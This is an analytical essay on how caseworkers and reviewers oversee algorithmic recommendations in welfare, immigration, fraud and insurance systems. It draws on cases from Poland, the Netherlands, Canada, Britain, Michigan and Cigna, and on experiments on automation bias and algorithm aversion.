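This reasoning is weak because a person can appeal only after a refusal. Somebody who learns that their profile excludes training has little reason to apply for it, and without an application there is no refusal. The woman in Poznań got a hearing because she applied despite her profile. Many others probably treated their profile as a final decision and didn't apply.

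In its explanation of the bill to abolish profiling, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, the government said that the adviser who conducts the interview makes the final decision on the profile. This also fits awkwardly with the ruling, because the profile did not count as a decision for the purpose of an appeal.

The second complaint succeeded because the Polish constitution requires an act of parliament to set out what information people must give the state and how the state collects it. The act on employment services left nearly all of this to the minister. The scoring rules and the official's power to change a profile appeared only in a questionnaire and a handbook that the ministry kept from the public. The Tribunal struck down the provision that allowed this and gave parliament twelve months to replace it.

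The government instead abolished profiling in 2019. By then, the state audit office had also found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to profile III. The Tribunal, however, had objected that the rules were in the wrong kind of document, and did not find that officials had too little influence over the result.

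Austrian courts came closer to addressing that question. Austria's employment service, the AMS, developed software that estimated each jobseeker's chance of finding work and sorted people into three groups, with counsellors free to change the result. The data protection authority prohibited it in 2020, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban later that year. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside because the lower court had not properly examined how far the counsellors' decisions would depend on the software's result. The Supreme Administrative Court relied on the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment on credit scores from the same month. This test is better than the Polish one because it depends on how officials use a classification and not only on how the rules describe it.

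### The Dutch "1x1" box

In Poland, the job centre that assigned a profile also used it. When one office assigns a class and another acts on it, the second office may not know what the first meant by it.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe analysed the scandal with methods from safety engineering in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*. One of their examples is a tick box called "1x1". A tick meant that a person's case needed further assessment, and by default it also marked people who had unknowingly filed a faulty return. Staff at the national debt collection centre wrongly believed that a tick meant verified fraud. They refused these people a personalised payment plan because people with verified fraud had no right to one.

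Officials, not software, refused those payment plans. They considered each request and applied what looked like the correct rule to a seemingly established fact. The collectors presumably assumed that a colleague had already investigated, while the colleague who left the tick in place could assume that somebody would investigate later.

The tax administration's central database of risk signals made such mistakes hard to catch. Enbergs and colleagues report that several divisions could add and update signals, each following its own standards, and that caseworkers could not tell who had entered, changed or acted on a signal. A collector who doubted a mark therefore had no obvious person to ask.

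Some of this would have been easy to prevent. If the field had contained "not yet assessed", a date and the name of the responsible office, a collector could hardly have mistaken it for proof. Another department that received Brandt's class, "high risk", without her score could just as easily conclude that she had probably cheated.

### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort applications for temporary resident visas, which visitors from many countries need. The department tries to keep the software's classifications from influencing officials at all. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the department's impact assessment and a technical review with 3,227 posts from Canadian immigration forums on Reddit.

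The software sorts applications into tiers by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. An officer then checks whether there are other grounds for refusing those applicants entry, and may reconsider their eligibility if something in the file affects it. Officers decide eligibility in all other cases. The software cannot refuse anyone, and officers do not see its sorting rules or its analysis of an application.

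This design avoids two of the Polish system's faults. No class leads directly to a refusal, and an officer who has not seen the software's reasoning cannot simply repeat it. The department's assessment accordingly rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

That rating seems too generous. An applicant in the automatic tier has already passed the eligibility test, while one outside it still faces an officer who may refuse. If the sorting rules favour some kinds of applicant for poor reasons, the others carry more of the risk of refusal even if every officer is fair. Officers can presumably also work out that if a file reaches them for an eligibility check, the software did not approve it. Hiding the analysis from officers protects their independence in individual cases, but because they do not know the rules, they are badly placed to notice a bad one.

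Applicants learn even less. Government reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the software's decision tree, partly because it is fairly easy to explain. But the explanations mostly stay inside the government. The published assessment gives little detail on which facts the model uses, how it defines the tiers or how the sorting affects the outcome, and many of the documents it mentions, such as those on bias testing, are not public.

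Refused applicants receive general grounds and turn to one another to work out what went wrong. One post described a traveller who had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour stopover in Canada. An officer refused the transit visa because of insufficient funds, and the poster asked whether that amount was not enough. Other applicants asked how much money to show in a bank account, or whether already having an American visa would speed things up.

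The posts cannot show how the software classified anyone, and only about 5% of them were directly about this type of visa. Officers wrote the refusals, and immigration lawyers have blamed the generic wording on Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool that condenses files for officers. The lack of reasons may therefore originate in the human stage of the process. Having an officer decide every refusal does not help applicants much if the officer's letter contains a standard paragraph.

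### Counting what officials reject

Agencies often publish figures that make an official's review look effective but do not measure whether it is. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to find risky requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first benefit. The department told parliament in a December 2025 letter that over three years its agents had reviewed and rejected around 7,000 requests the model had flagged as high-risk. This saved less than £5 million, or at most about £700 a request.

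An agent reviewed each of these requests, so formally the model rejected nobody. But the 7,000 include only the flagged requests that agents went on to reject. If the model had flagged 7,500, agents would have rejected 93% of them, which could mean either that the model was excellent or that agents approved its suggestions without much thought. If it had flagged 70,000, agents would have cleared nine out of ten. Their review would have protected many people, but the false flags would have wasted agents' time and delayed honest claimants.

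To tell these situations apart, parliament would need the total number of flags and the share that agents cleared. It would also help to know how often claimants successfully challenged a rejection, since a rejection does not prove that the request was fraudulent.

### When the class settles the case

A classification is most likely to settle a case when the rules attach rights to it. In Poland, an official could not send a woman in profile III on an ordinary training course, because the course was not open to people in that profile. To make an exception, the official had to change her whole classification. If officials had only used the profile to decide which programmes to consider first, they could have sent her on the course without reclassifying her.

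When officials have to justify only their departures from the assigned class, accepting it is the easier choice in every doubtful case. Asking for a justification is still sensible, because unexplained overrides would bring back the arbitrary differences that the system was meant to remove. An office could ask for a sentence of explanation whether the official accepts or overrides the class, at least in a random sample of files. This would take time that busy job centres lack, but it would also show whether officials had looked at anything besides the class.

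Officials who see a class without its reasons can only trust or distrust it. Canada's approach of withholding the analysis can work if the officer assesses the whole application afresh. It would not have worked at Brandt's housing office, where a caseworker with forty open files had to respond to the words "high risk". A caseworker who relies on the class needs to see the reasons for it and how uncertain it is. When a class is passed to other offices, as the "1x1" tick was, they need this information too.

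An office can test how much its classes affect decisions by comparing people just on either side of a boundary. Under the simpler description of the Polish formula, a person with 59 points was in profile II and a person with 60 was in profile III, although their circumstances were nearly the same. If officials were deciding case by case, people with 59 and 60 points would receive similar help on average. A sharp drop in help between the two scores would show that it depended on the class rather than on officials' judgment. The comparison becomes unreliable if officials choose answers that keep people below the boundary, but the office could detect this because unusually many people would have 58 or 59 points.

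## How caseworkers approve or reject a recommendation

Brandt's caseworker could have rejected the hold at sign-off, the step at which a person approves or rejects a recommendation, but approving it was not necessarily careless. Brandt's score of 0.22 was above the manager's cut-off of 0.15, so the office's policy was to investigate. A caseworker who follows that policy should reject the hold only after finding evidence that brings the chance below 15%. The March payslip could be such evidence, unlike the words "high risk".

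A caseworker with no information beyond what the model used has little reason to reject its recommendation. Overrides depend on whether caseworkers can get better evidence and on what happens to them when they act on it.

### What the caseworker can find out

If the caseworker's screen had listed Brandt's wages by month and employer, two identical entries for March would have stood out.

The order in which a caseworker sees the file and the software's classification also matters. A caseworker who reads the file first can form an opinion and then compare it with the classification, but one who sees "high risk" first may take the late payslip as a sign that Brandt has something to hide. Reading first requires caseworkers to read every file properly, so an office with a backlog will be tempted to show the classification at the top.

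A caseworker with forty files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about eleven minutes for each, which is enough to read a screen but not to call a hotel's payroll office and wait for an answer. If the only buttons are "approve" and "reject", a caseworker who suspects that the tax figure is wrong will probably approve the recommendation anyway. A third button for requesting evidence would help, but only if Brandt still receives her money while the office waits for the payslip, because otherwise the request is another hold on her payment.

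### What an override costs the caseworker

Caseworkers also have a cut-off of their own, which depends on what each kind of mistake costs them personally. Let q be the chance, in the caseworker's opinion, that the recommendation is wrong. Approving a wrong recommendation costs the caseworker A, rejecting a correct one costs R, and the work of rejecting, such as writing a justification, costs W. Rejecting is then the better choice for the caseworker when

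q × A > (1 − q) × R + W

which rearranges to

q > (R + W) / (A + R)

If a supervisor treats approving a wrong recommendation and rejecting a correct one as equally serious (A and R are both 10), and the effort of rejecting, W, is 1, the caseworker will reject a recommendation that is more than 55% likely to be wrong (11 / 20). In many offices, caseworkers are rarely blamed for approving a wrong hold but are blamed for missing a fraud. If this lowers A to 2, the caseworker needs to be about 92% sure that the recommendation is wrong before rejecting it (11 / 12). If a longer form then raises W to 3, the threshold exceeds 100% (13 / 12), so even a caseworker who is certain the recommendation is wrong would do better to approve it.

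These numbers are invented, and real caseworkers do not calculate like this. Many also care about the applicant, which raises A even if a supervisor does nothing. But the formula explains why small changes in procedure can have large effects. Defaults work the same way. If a hold takes effect unless somebody objects, even opening the file adds to the effort of overriding it.

Most of what discourages caseworkers from rejecting a recommendation comes from the workplace. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why Polish job centre staff rarely overrode a profiling system that they criticised. It points to unclear policy, managers' interpretations of that policy, electronic surveillance of staff, and working conditions. Staff also differed in how they saw their responsibility. According to HIIG,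 many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others treated its result as one part of a broader diagnosis.

In 2025 the same two researchers developed this into a general framework in *How Context Matters*. They argue that earlier research focused on the mental limits that lead people to rely too much on machines, and neglected the setting. The table applies the framework's four types of factor to Brandt's housing office.

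| Type of factor | Example at the housing office | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | No rule explains when to depart from the class | The caseworker cannot tell a correction from a breach of policy |
| Organisation | The supervisor counts closed files | Calling an employer looks like slow work |
| Professionalism | The caseworker thinks of the hold as the computer's decision | Nobody feels responsible for checking it |
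| Technology | The screen shows the class but not the tax entries | The error stays out of sight |

One country's system cannot show how much each factor matters elsewhere. But if staff already distrust the software and approve its results anyway, training them to be more sceptical will not change much. Their supervisors would have to stop penalising them for acting on their doubts.

### Michigan: staff who applied the same wrong rule

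Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer program to identify fraud. The program decided many cases by itself and referred others to investigators. The state later re-examined the fraud penalties that people had not appealed, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

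| How the agency decided | Cases re-examined | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93% error rate for the program comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

The error rate was half as high in cases that investigators handled. They may well have helped, but nobody assigned the cases at random, and those that reached an investigator may have differed from the start. In most of the reversed cases, the agency had overpaid someone who had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. Even so, a 44% error rate is very poor for fraud accusations that a person has worked on.

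The reasons for the reversals explain why staff did not do better. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of these reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $7,800 for the quarter, which averages $600 a week over thirteen weeks, so the person appears to have worked while claiming benefits. An investigator who accepted the averaging would confirm the fraud finding.

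The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The agency then reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers were reluctant to do this, so the agency reversed some cases for lack of evidence, without establishing innocence.

In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the decisive information had arrived after the original decision. Together with the averaged wages, these categories cover almost 95% of the reversals. Reviewing the same information more carefully would have prevented few of them, because investigators needed a different rule or a conversation with the person they were accusing. In most of the remaining cases, there had been no overpayment, which a careful investigator might have noticed.

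### Cigna: a second per claim

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, gave its reviewers neither time nor new evidence. Its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system checks whether the diagnosis code on a claim is among those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it is not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs, for denial.

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records showing that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Former employees said the doctors signed off denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one recalled that a batch of fifty took ten seconds. A monthly scorecard showed each doctor how many cases they had cleared.

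The system was meant to be fast. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so for cheap tests it had made more sense to pay the bill. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year, saving about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than a proper review would have cost, so Cigna could hardly have saved money on these denials if it had required a doctor to judge each claim carefully.

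One patient, Nick van Terheyden, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary", although it had confirmed the deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. The second doctor had apparently consulted his records and still reached an absurd conclusion, so time and access to the file do not always lead to a sound decision.

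Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures and speeds up payment, with 94% of the claims paid automatically. According to the company, the review does not deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, and a doctor's office can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also said that medical directors review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny claims, and that the software only matches codes, without algorithms or artificial intelligence.

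The statement is partly a fair correction, since a denied bill is less serious than denied treatment and many mismatches must be coding mistakes. But the 94% are claims that the software paid without involving a doctor. The statement does not give the share of the other 6% in which a doctor refused to deny the claim, which would show whether the doctors' review did anything. Cigna (2025) also denied in court that code matching counts as an algorithm, but that makes no difference to how much attention a claim received.

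Six patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. Three of them offered no evidence against a Cigna medical officer's sworn statement, so the judge found in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that their claims had not been reviewed through PxDx. Courthouse News reported that parts of the case went ahead because Cigna itself requires a doctor to evaluate medical need. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides were still taking testimony in August 2026, and the trial was set for November 2027.

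### The Home Office: reasons only for rejection

Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends which enforcement action a caseworker should consider next, such as preparing someone's removal from the country. The caseworker accepts or rejects the recommendation, and under some rules can also put it on hold.

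Caseworkers must enter an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, according to the tool's training materials cited in Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025). Privacy International also found that, under several sets of rules, staff had longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. It believes both features nudge staff towards accepting recommendations, and asked the regulator to investigate.

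The Home Office disagrees. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department says it has no targets for acceptance or rejection and encourages staff to reject actions they consider inappropriate. A caseworker who accepts a recommendation must still enter the action in another system before it is carried out. That step gives the caseworker a second chance to think and makes accepting more work, which partly offsets the extra work of explaining a rejection. But it does not require a reason, so IPIC may not show why the Home Office chose to act against a person. The ICO accepted the department's description, but it was ruling on a request for documents and did not examine how well staff review cases.

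An internal evaluation of the pilot found an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working. It also found that staff who rejected recommendations chose the reason "not listed" disproportionately often. Caseworkers therefore still had to make the effort of giving reasons, but the Home Office learned little about what was wrong with the recommendations.

A related tool supported regular reviews of people whom the Home Office tracks by GPS while they are on immigration bail. It could recommend keeping the ankle tag or switching to a handheld device, but not ending the tracking. The training materials told caseworkers to consider whether tracking was proportionate at all, but according to Privacy International the review forms had no ready-made text for ending the tracking. Between May and August 2023 the Home Office carried out 1,768 of these reviews and ended the tracking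 in 0.9% of them.

Quality checks also seem to have encouraged caseworkers to keep people on ankle tags. The training materials suggest that a caseworker who kept someone on a tag would at most receive feedback, whereas a decision to switch to the handheld device could be returned for amendment. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved work. Privacy International disputes that its use ended then, citing a May 2024 letter that mentions an automated recommendation.

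### When a language model writes the summary

Language models can now draft the case summary that a caseworker reads, or the letter that announces the decision. Suppose a model summarises Brandt's file by stating that the tax office's figure is higher than her declared income, that she has had two employers in six months, and that she sent a document late. A caseworker who checks these statements against the file will find no mistake, because they are all true. But the summary leaves out the duplicate entry for March, which is the only fact that could have prevented the hold.

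Invented facts are easier to catch than omissions, because the caseworker can look for the source of each statement. To find an omission, somebody has to read the file, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. If reading a file takes 30 minutes and checking a summary takes 5, the office saves 25 minutes per case. Also reading one file in five in full would add an average of 6 minutes per case, reducing the saving to 19, but the office would learn how often its summaries leave out something decisive. If it measured only time saved and false statements, it would count the summary of Brandt's file as a success.

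Omissions are probably most common in cases that depend on judgement. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was worried about staying involved with some families for too long. Its caseworkers write a plan with goals for each family and then record what happens in notes. The researchers used Llama 3.1, a language model that can run on an organisation's own computers, to pick out the notes relevant to those goals, and compared its choices with their own labels.

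They concluded that such tools could help caseworkers notice progress and gaps in their work. But the tools missed developments that take a social worker's training to recognise, and the practitioners would have wanted support with those. For example, one plan included the goal that a parent learn to control his anger. A note that he attended a course is easy to find, but evidence that he has changed may be in a caseworker's description of an ordinary visit.

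The study used past notes and did not test whether caseworkers with the tool made better decisions. Llama 3.1 is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which would probably miss less. But no model can summarise what a caseworker chose not to write down, as the Danish caseworkers did with their "heavy" and "light" cases.

Drafted decisions also make an override more work, because the caseworker has to write a new text instead of sending the draft. The Home Office's tagging tool had this effect without a language model. It filled in parts of the review form automatically, and according to Privacy International, the standard text stated that the tool had already considered proportionality. Caseworkers who signed the form were therefore endorsing an assessment they might never have made.

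A language model can make such text much more convincing. Canada's visa refusals looked like standard paragraphs, but a letter drafted by a model could mention Brandt's hotel, her dates of employment and her late payslip. An appeals officer would find it hard to tell whether the caseworker had considered any of these details. One remedy is for caseworkers to record their decision and main reason before they see a draft, and for the model to write the letter from that record.

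### What a low override rate can mean

Agencies sometimes cite a low override rate as evidence that their software is good. The table shows three invented offices, each with 1,000 recommendations and an override rate of 2%.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewer | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
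| Poor software, passive reviewer | 400 | 20 | 0 | 380 |
| Poor software, overrides at random | 400 | 8 | 12 | 404 |

All three offices would report 20 overrides, even though the reviewer in the third makes the results slightly worse. The override rate depends on how often the software is wrong and how well the reviewer notices its errors, and an office cannot work out both from the rate alone.

The Home Office's "increased accepted rate" could mean that IPIC's recommendations were better than the old ones, or that staff had stopped questioning them. A low override rate can also have causes that have little to do with either. Polish officials overrode very few profiles, partly because some of them changed the answers used to produce the profile instead. Reviews of GPS tags rarely ended the tracking, but the tool never recommended ending it.

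Appeals are not a reliable substitute for careful review. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If four in five of those appeals succeeded, they would reverse 4% of denials, even if most of the other denials were also wrong.

Michigan's figures are more informative because the agency went back to cases that nobody had appealed. Other offices could do the same with a random sample of approved recommendations. A second official, who does not know the outcome, would need time to read the whole file and permission to contact the applicant. If this official would have rejected 2% of the sample, the software is probably good, but a figure of 40% would mean the first reviewers were letting errors through. The second official must also be free to question the rules. If Michigan had re-examined its cases while it still averaged wages over a quarter, it would probably have upheld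 most of the findings it later reversed.

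## How well reviewers catch errors in experiments

An office can calculate two rates for a reviewer by having a second official re-examine a sample of the files. The hit rate, h, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overturns. Among the three invented offices with the same override rate, the careful reviewer had a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.2%, while the reviewer who overrode at random had a rate of 2% for both.

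### When review reduces errors

Let e be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong. If the decision is a simple yes or no, overturning a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer, and overturning a right one always creates an error. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

h × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer with a hit rate of 40% corrects 40 of them. If the same reviewer has a false alarm rate of 5%, they also overturn 45 of the 900 right ones, and the office ends up with 105 errors instead of 100. Errors increase despite the low false alarm rate because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one.

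The condition becomes harder to meet as software improves. The table keeps the reviewer the same and changes only the software.

| Software errors in 1,000 cases | Corrected by the reviewer | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 35 | 215 |
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 40 | 16 | 48 | 72 |
| 10 | 4 | 50 | 56 |

This reviewer breaks even when the share of wrong recommendations is f / (h + f), or about 11%. If the software is wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors must overturn fewer than one in 247 correct recommendations to fix more errors than they add.

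A sensible reviewer would become more reluctant to intervene as the software improved. In signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, this means raising the criterion, which is how much evidence a person requires before acting. The criterion is separate from sensitivity, which is how well the person can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the reviewer in the table could lower the false alarm rate to 1% by requiring stronger evidence, but the hit rate would fall to about 17.5%. With 100 wrong recommendations in 1,000, that reviewer would correct 17 or 18 and wrongly change 9 of the correct ones. The office would have about 92 errors instead of 105, with no change in the reviewer's sensitivity.

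*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies this theory to people who make decisions with the help of AI. It warns that two systems can result in the same overall performance but lead their users to weigh evidence differently and make different kinds of error. An office that compares only accuracy would miss these differences.

### When one error is worse than the other

If correcting a wrong recommendation prevents harm B, and overturning a right one causes harm C, the condition becomes

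h × e × B > f × (1 − e) × C

In the example with 40 corrections and 45 new errors, review is worthwhile if B is more than 1.125 times C. But a single pair of values for B and C is too crude for Brandt's housing office, where the system may wrongly recommend holding an honest household's money or paying a household with undeclared income. The table applies the same reviewer to the 1,000 applications the auditors checked.

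| | Flagged files | Unflagged files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 95 | 10 |
| Corrected | 38 | 4 |
| Right recommendations | 40 | 855 |
| Overturned | 2 | 43 |

On the flagged files, the reviewer spares 38 honest households a hold but lets 2 households with undeclared income through. On the unflagged files, the reviewer catches 4 more households with undeclared income but holds the money of 43 honest ones. The manager's cut-off implied that missing a household with undeclared income is 5.7 times as bad as a wrong hold. With that weighting, reviewing the flagged files does far more good than harm (38 against about 11), but reviewing the unflagged files does not (about 23 against 43). The results differ because 70% of the flags are wrong, while only about 1% of the unflagged files should have been flagged.

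Measuring how well reviewers catch errors requires a way to tell which recommendations are wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a system that selects candidates for job interviews. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which could count as unfair under a minimum ratio set by the system's provider, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. If the employer has not adopted the provider's standard, nobody can tell whether a reviewer who objects has caught an error or raised a false alarm.

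### Following advice too much or too little

Automation bias lowers the hit rate. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias causes. People commit errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as Brandt's caseworker may have done, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to reject advice from software even when it is good, raises the false alarm rate.

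A caseworker may approve a wrong recommendation for reasons other than automation bias. They may have had no evidence against it, or they might have made the same mistake without advice. To test for automation bias, researchers can give some participants the same case without advice, or tell others that the advice came from a human expert.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, two public administration researchers, tested whether people follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In two studies, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The result doesn't show that people used either kind of advice well, since they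 may have trusted both too much.

The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype and discount it when it does not. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert.

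When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suggested that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study cannot show how the same officials would have behaved before the scandal or whether any effect has lasted.

Selective adherence is hard to see in an office's overall figures. Suppose a caseworker reviews equal numbers of wrong flags on immigrants and on applicants born in the country, and corrects 20% of those on immigrants and 60% of the others. The overall hit rate is 40%, the same as for a caseworker who corrects 40% in each group. An office would have to calculate h and f for each group to notice the difference.

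Algorithm aversion may be at least as common as automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected right advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. These figures are shares of all trials, so they also depend on how often the advice was wrong and cannot be used as hit and false alarm rates. They do show that the cadets' greater resistance to bad advice was not matched by a similar willingness to take good advice.

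The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. People who liked AI more also corrected fewer. The effect of effort is consistent with the Polish job centres, where officials had to write a justification only when they changed a profile.

### A European experiment on hiring and lending

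Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory system from affecting their decisions, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most of the team worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller account of the same experiment.

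To get applicants whose true performance they knew, the researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany. For the hiring task, each person had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. For the lending task, each received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300 through an investment, and then chose how much to return to the lender. On average, people solved 61 sums and returned 108 units.

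The researchers trained two models for each task. The "fair" model used age, education, income and a score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence, which stood in for an interview. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between two applicants twelve times. The researchers randomly gave a third of them no AI system, a third the fair one and a third the generic one. Those with a system saw its grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. The researchers told them how their system treated gender and nationality, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They paid all the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants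 had performed.

Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one, but neither had much influence on their choices. Despite the warning, users of the generic system later rated it no less fair than users of the fair system rated theirs.

The professionals lost money by ignoring the advice. Lenders with the generic system chose applicants who returned 110 units on average, while the applicants it recommended returned 120. In hiring, the figures were 60 and 65 sums. Without any system, the professionals did not do significantly better than chance. The true loss is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people the professionals were choosing between, so the training data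 included the outcomes the models were predicting.

The advice still affected whom the professionals chose. Without a system, they favoured women, and with the fair system this bias disappeared. According to the conference paper, the generic system turned the preference for women into a bias against them. But according to the detailed analysis in the longer report, it reduced the overall gender gap, and a bias against women appeared among male professionals. German professionals preferred German applicants when they decided alone. The fair system did not change that, and the generic system pushed choices further against Italians.

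People who followed the advice little more than half the time could still pass on its bias, because advice that always leans the same way can shift the results across thousands of choices even if its effect on each one is small. A reviewer who rejects many recommendations may therefore look independent and still produce a discriminatory pattern.

The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices. Those who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, and these preferences had about the same influence with either system as without one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and that they followed the generic system more often when its preferences matched their own. The first conclusion fits the low rate of compliance. The second finding is limited evidence of selective adherence,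 because somebody who prefers men will often agree with a system that favours men even if they ignore its advice.

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants, who talked through some of the choices aloud. Most looked at how characteristics fitted together instead of adding up grades, and they doubted that software could judge soft qualities such as interview performance. They also tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. One asked whose perspective he was supposed to take and said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Many had no guidance on when to override a recommendation and no feedback on whether a decision had turned out well.

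Comments from thirteen volunteers can't explain how 1,411 people behaved, but they do show a problem that better software would not solve. A reviewer who believes the employer wants what the biased system recommends may see the bias and approve the recommendation anyway. That reviewer has the information and power needed for oversight but lacks fitting intentions, one of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions.

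### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

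People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The second comparison is more informative for an agency that already has the software. If the software is better than the agency's staff, staff who approve all its outputs will also do better than staff working alone, even though their review adds nothing.

Combining people with an AI produced better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a caseworker does at sign-off.

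Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment, in which the AI was equally accurate.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, errors fell from 27% to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes (17 / 27), and more if they changed any right answers to wrong ones. With the hotel reviews, errors rose from 27% to 31%. If people corrected 40% of the AI's mistakes there, they must also have changed about 20% of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. This is a problem for human review in government because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, many of these systems are built to make better decisions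 than human experts do.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, which includes chatbots. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the results. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the 2024 analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, a small sample for so much automated reading, but the close match with the 2024 result makes a serious error less likely.

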